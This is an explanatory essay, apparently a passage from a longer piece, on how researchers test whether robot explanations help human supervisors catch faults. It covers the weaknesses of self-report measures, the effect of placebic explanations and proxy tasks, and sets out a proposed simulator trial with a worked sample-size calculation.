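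*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024), a later review of explanation methods, narrowed 803 search results to 22 papers. Half of these proposed a way to evaluate the explanations, but the review found no common method. Some counted words or measured response times, while others asked users how credible or brief an explanation seemed.

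Eighteen of the 22 papers used only simulations, three used only real robots and one used both. Only one of the four papers with a real robot also proposed a way to evaluate its explanations. Twelve papers concerned social or domestic robots, and none concerned medical or military ones. The field as a whole may do worse than these figures, because Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues had already excluded papers with low quality scores, and a paper earned points for running an experiment and for evaluating its explanations.

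User studies don't always measure the right thing. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) covers 71 papers on robots that share a space with people. The survey defines understanding as the purpose of transparency, but only 24 of the papers measured it. Most of the questions in those 24 papers began with "I understand" or similar wording, so they measured whether people thought they understood the robot.

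### How common shortcuts distort the results

Asking people how well they understand a robot is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people saw two versions of a robot's eyes and answered six questions about how well they felt able to perceive, understand and predict the robot's information processing. The average score was 4.9 for one version and 3.42 for the other. The questionnaire did not test whether they could predict the robot's next movement. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 students and academics read about a robot's surprising behaviour and rated the usefulness of six explanations, but they had no task in which to use them.

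Measuring performance helps only if the task resembles the real one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns about artificial exercises that stand in for actual decisions. In a DARPA study on collapsed lungs, radiologists who received explanations were better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. That is a success if the goal is to understand the software, but doctors can't catch its mistakes if they can't tell whether its answer is right.

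Sensible measures of the same explanation can give conflicting results. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues note that an explanation may slow down a person's approval of a robot's decisions while preventing more errors. Judged by speed alone, such an explanation would seem to fail. They add that users' opinions and performance cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful.

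If the robot never errs during an experiment, an explanation that makes people less critical will improve their results. Very frequent errors give people good reason to keep checking, so the experiment may overestimate how often they would catch a reliable robot's rare faults.

People may also respond to the presence of text regardless of its content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier experiments with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. In one experiment, placebic explanations changed people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, people were much more likely to agree with an AI system when they got a placebic explanation than when they got none. In a further experiment, however, placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

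*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of written explanations for forecasts of household electricity use, with two language models standing in for human readers. The explanations increased the models' confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. The presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. Models given explanations also appeared less likely to flag unreliable forecasts. These results are not evidence of how human supervisors behave, but they are a reason to run the same test on them.

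Suppose supervisors catch 60% of faults with no text, 66% with text that explains nothing, and 70% with real explanations. Without the second condition, researchers would credit the explanations with the whole ten-point increase. But six of those points come from having something new on the screen to attract attention, which a beep might do nearly as well. Few researchers check for this. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) searched a large computing library and found only four user studies that compared a working system with a sham one, and 11 that compared a sham system with a baseline.

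Suh and colleagues found that many studies recruited students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and that others relied on two or three experts. Students might benefit more than professionals from explanations because they know less, or benefit less because they can't tell when a reason makes no sense, so it is unclear which way they bias the results. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

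Short study sessions don't capture the boredom of real supervision or the gradual effect of experience. Turek notes that measures can change over time. The online study for *HiBRIDGE* (2026) tested explanations of how a robot joins a conversation between two people. Participants watched 14 video clips of 30 to 50 seconds each, less than 12 minutes in total. People who read every explanation in a session that short may stop reading them after a few weeks of use.

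Video also removes some of the supervisor's work. Many of the *HiBRIDGE* clips paused just before the robot intervened, and participants had to work out what it would do. The pause showed them when to pay attention, whereas a supervisor has to notice that moment without help. People watching a video also can't stop the robot, and their mistakes have no consequences.

Finally, an average can improve while oversight gets worse. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions, of which ten are faulty.

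| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions stopped, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Sound decisions stopped by mistake, out of 990 | 20 | 5 |
| Correct responses, out of 1,000 | 976 | 988 |

Accuracy rises from 97.6% to 98.8%, although the supervisor now misses seven faults instead of four. A supervisor who never stopped the robot would be 99% accurate.

### A sounder test

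A company testing whether its nuclear rover's explanations help people catch faults could avoid most of these problems. It would recruit people who already supervise such machines, or train others to the same standard. Each would work two four-hour shifts in a realistic simulator, where the rover makes about one decision a minute.

Four of the 480 decisions would be faulty. The causes should be realistic and varied, such as dust on the lens, an outdated map, a failing radiation sensor or a badly written rule. Supervisors would not know how many faults to expect. The rover should also make some odd but correct detours, for example around tools that a maintenance crew has left on the floor. Otherwise, a supervisor could catch every fault by stopping the rover whenever it left its route.

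The company would randomly divide the supervisors into two groups. One group might read "Going to Waypoint C because the camera shows an obstacle on the way to Waypoint B", and the other "Going to Waypoint C because the planner has compared the available routes and selected this one". Both sentences have 16 words, but the second gives the supervisor nothing to check. Both groups would have the same controls and the same view from a wall camera. A third group with no text would show whether uninformative text has an effect by itself.

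The rover's own software should produce the real explanations, including during faults. If researchers wrote them by hand, they might unintentionally point out each fault, whereas software that misclassifies dust as an obstacle will report an obstacle.

The main result would be the share of faults that supervisors catch in time to prevent harm. The researchers would also count false interventions, since a group could catch more faults just by stopping the rover more often.

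Average time to intervene can be misleading when supervisors miss some faults. Suppose one supervisor catches only an easy fault, after 10 seconds, while another catches the same fault equally fast and a harder one after 40 seconds. The second supervisor's average is 25 seconds, which looks worse than the first's 10 even though the second caught more faults. It would be fairer to report the share of all faults, including missed ones, that each group caught within 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

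### How many faults the test needs

Suppose supervisors catch, on average, 60% of faults with the empty text and 70% with real explanations, and each group has 100 fault trials. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups of this size by about seven percentage points, so a ten-point gap would not be convincing.

The standard formula for the number of trials per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

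The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The two groups together need 706 fault trials, or 353 each. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% would need only about 79 per group, so small studies can reliably detect only large effects.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but a supervisor's alertness or fatigue tends to affect several trials. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of faults each person sees and *r* is how similar one person's results are to each other. With four faults per person and an assumed *r* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, so each group needs 459 trials, or 115 supervisors. The two groups together need 230 people and 1,840 hours in the simulator, excluding training.

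Showing each person 20 faults would reduce the total to 104 people, but they would then meet a fault every 24 minutes on average and probably become more alert than they are at work. By comparison, van de Merwe and colleagues recruited 34 navigators for their experiment with ship displays. With 34 supervisors and four faults each, this test would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the improvement.

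### Why researchers seldom run such tests

Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that some researchers avoid user studies because they lack time and participants. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues think that limited space and hardware, and perhaps the COVID-19 pandemic, led many to use simulations. Professionals are especially hard to recruit. A country may not have 230 people who supervise robots in nuclear stores, and their employers need them at work. Researchers also need a good simulator, because it would be irresponsible to create dangerous faults in a working store.

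Researchers and manufacturers also have little incentive to test whether explanations meet their stated goals. A robotics researcher can usually publish a new way to generate explanations with a small study or none, while a large trial takes years and may find no benefit. A manufacturer can advertise high satisfaction scores and has little reason to pay for a test that might show its customers missing faults. If a software update changes how the robot produces explanations before a trial ends, the results may also no longer apply.

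Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than they look. Pilots and reactor operators already train in simulators, so researchers could add a few fault trials to those sessions over several years. Several laboratories could also share one test and combine their results. DARPA's programme had 1,900 participants in guided sessions, more than eight times as many as this test needs, but it spread them over many studies with different tasks.
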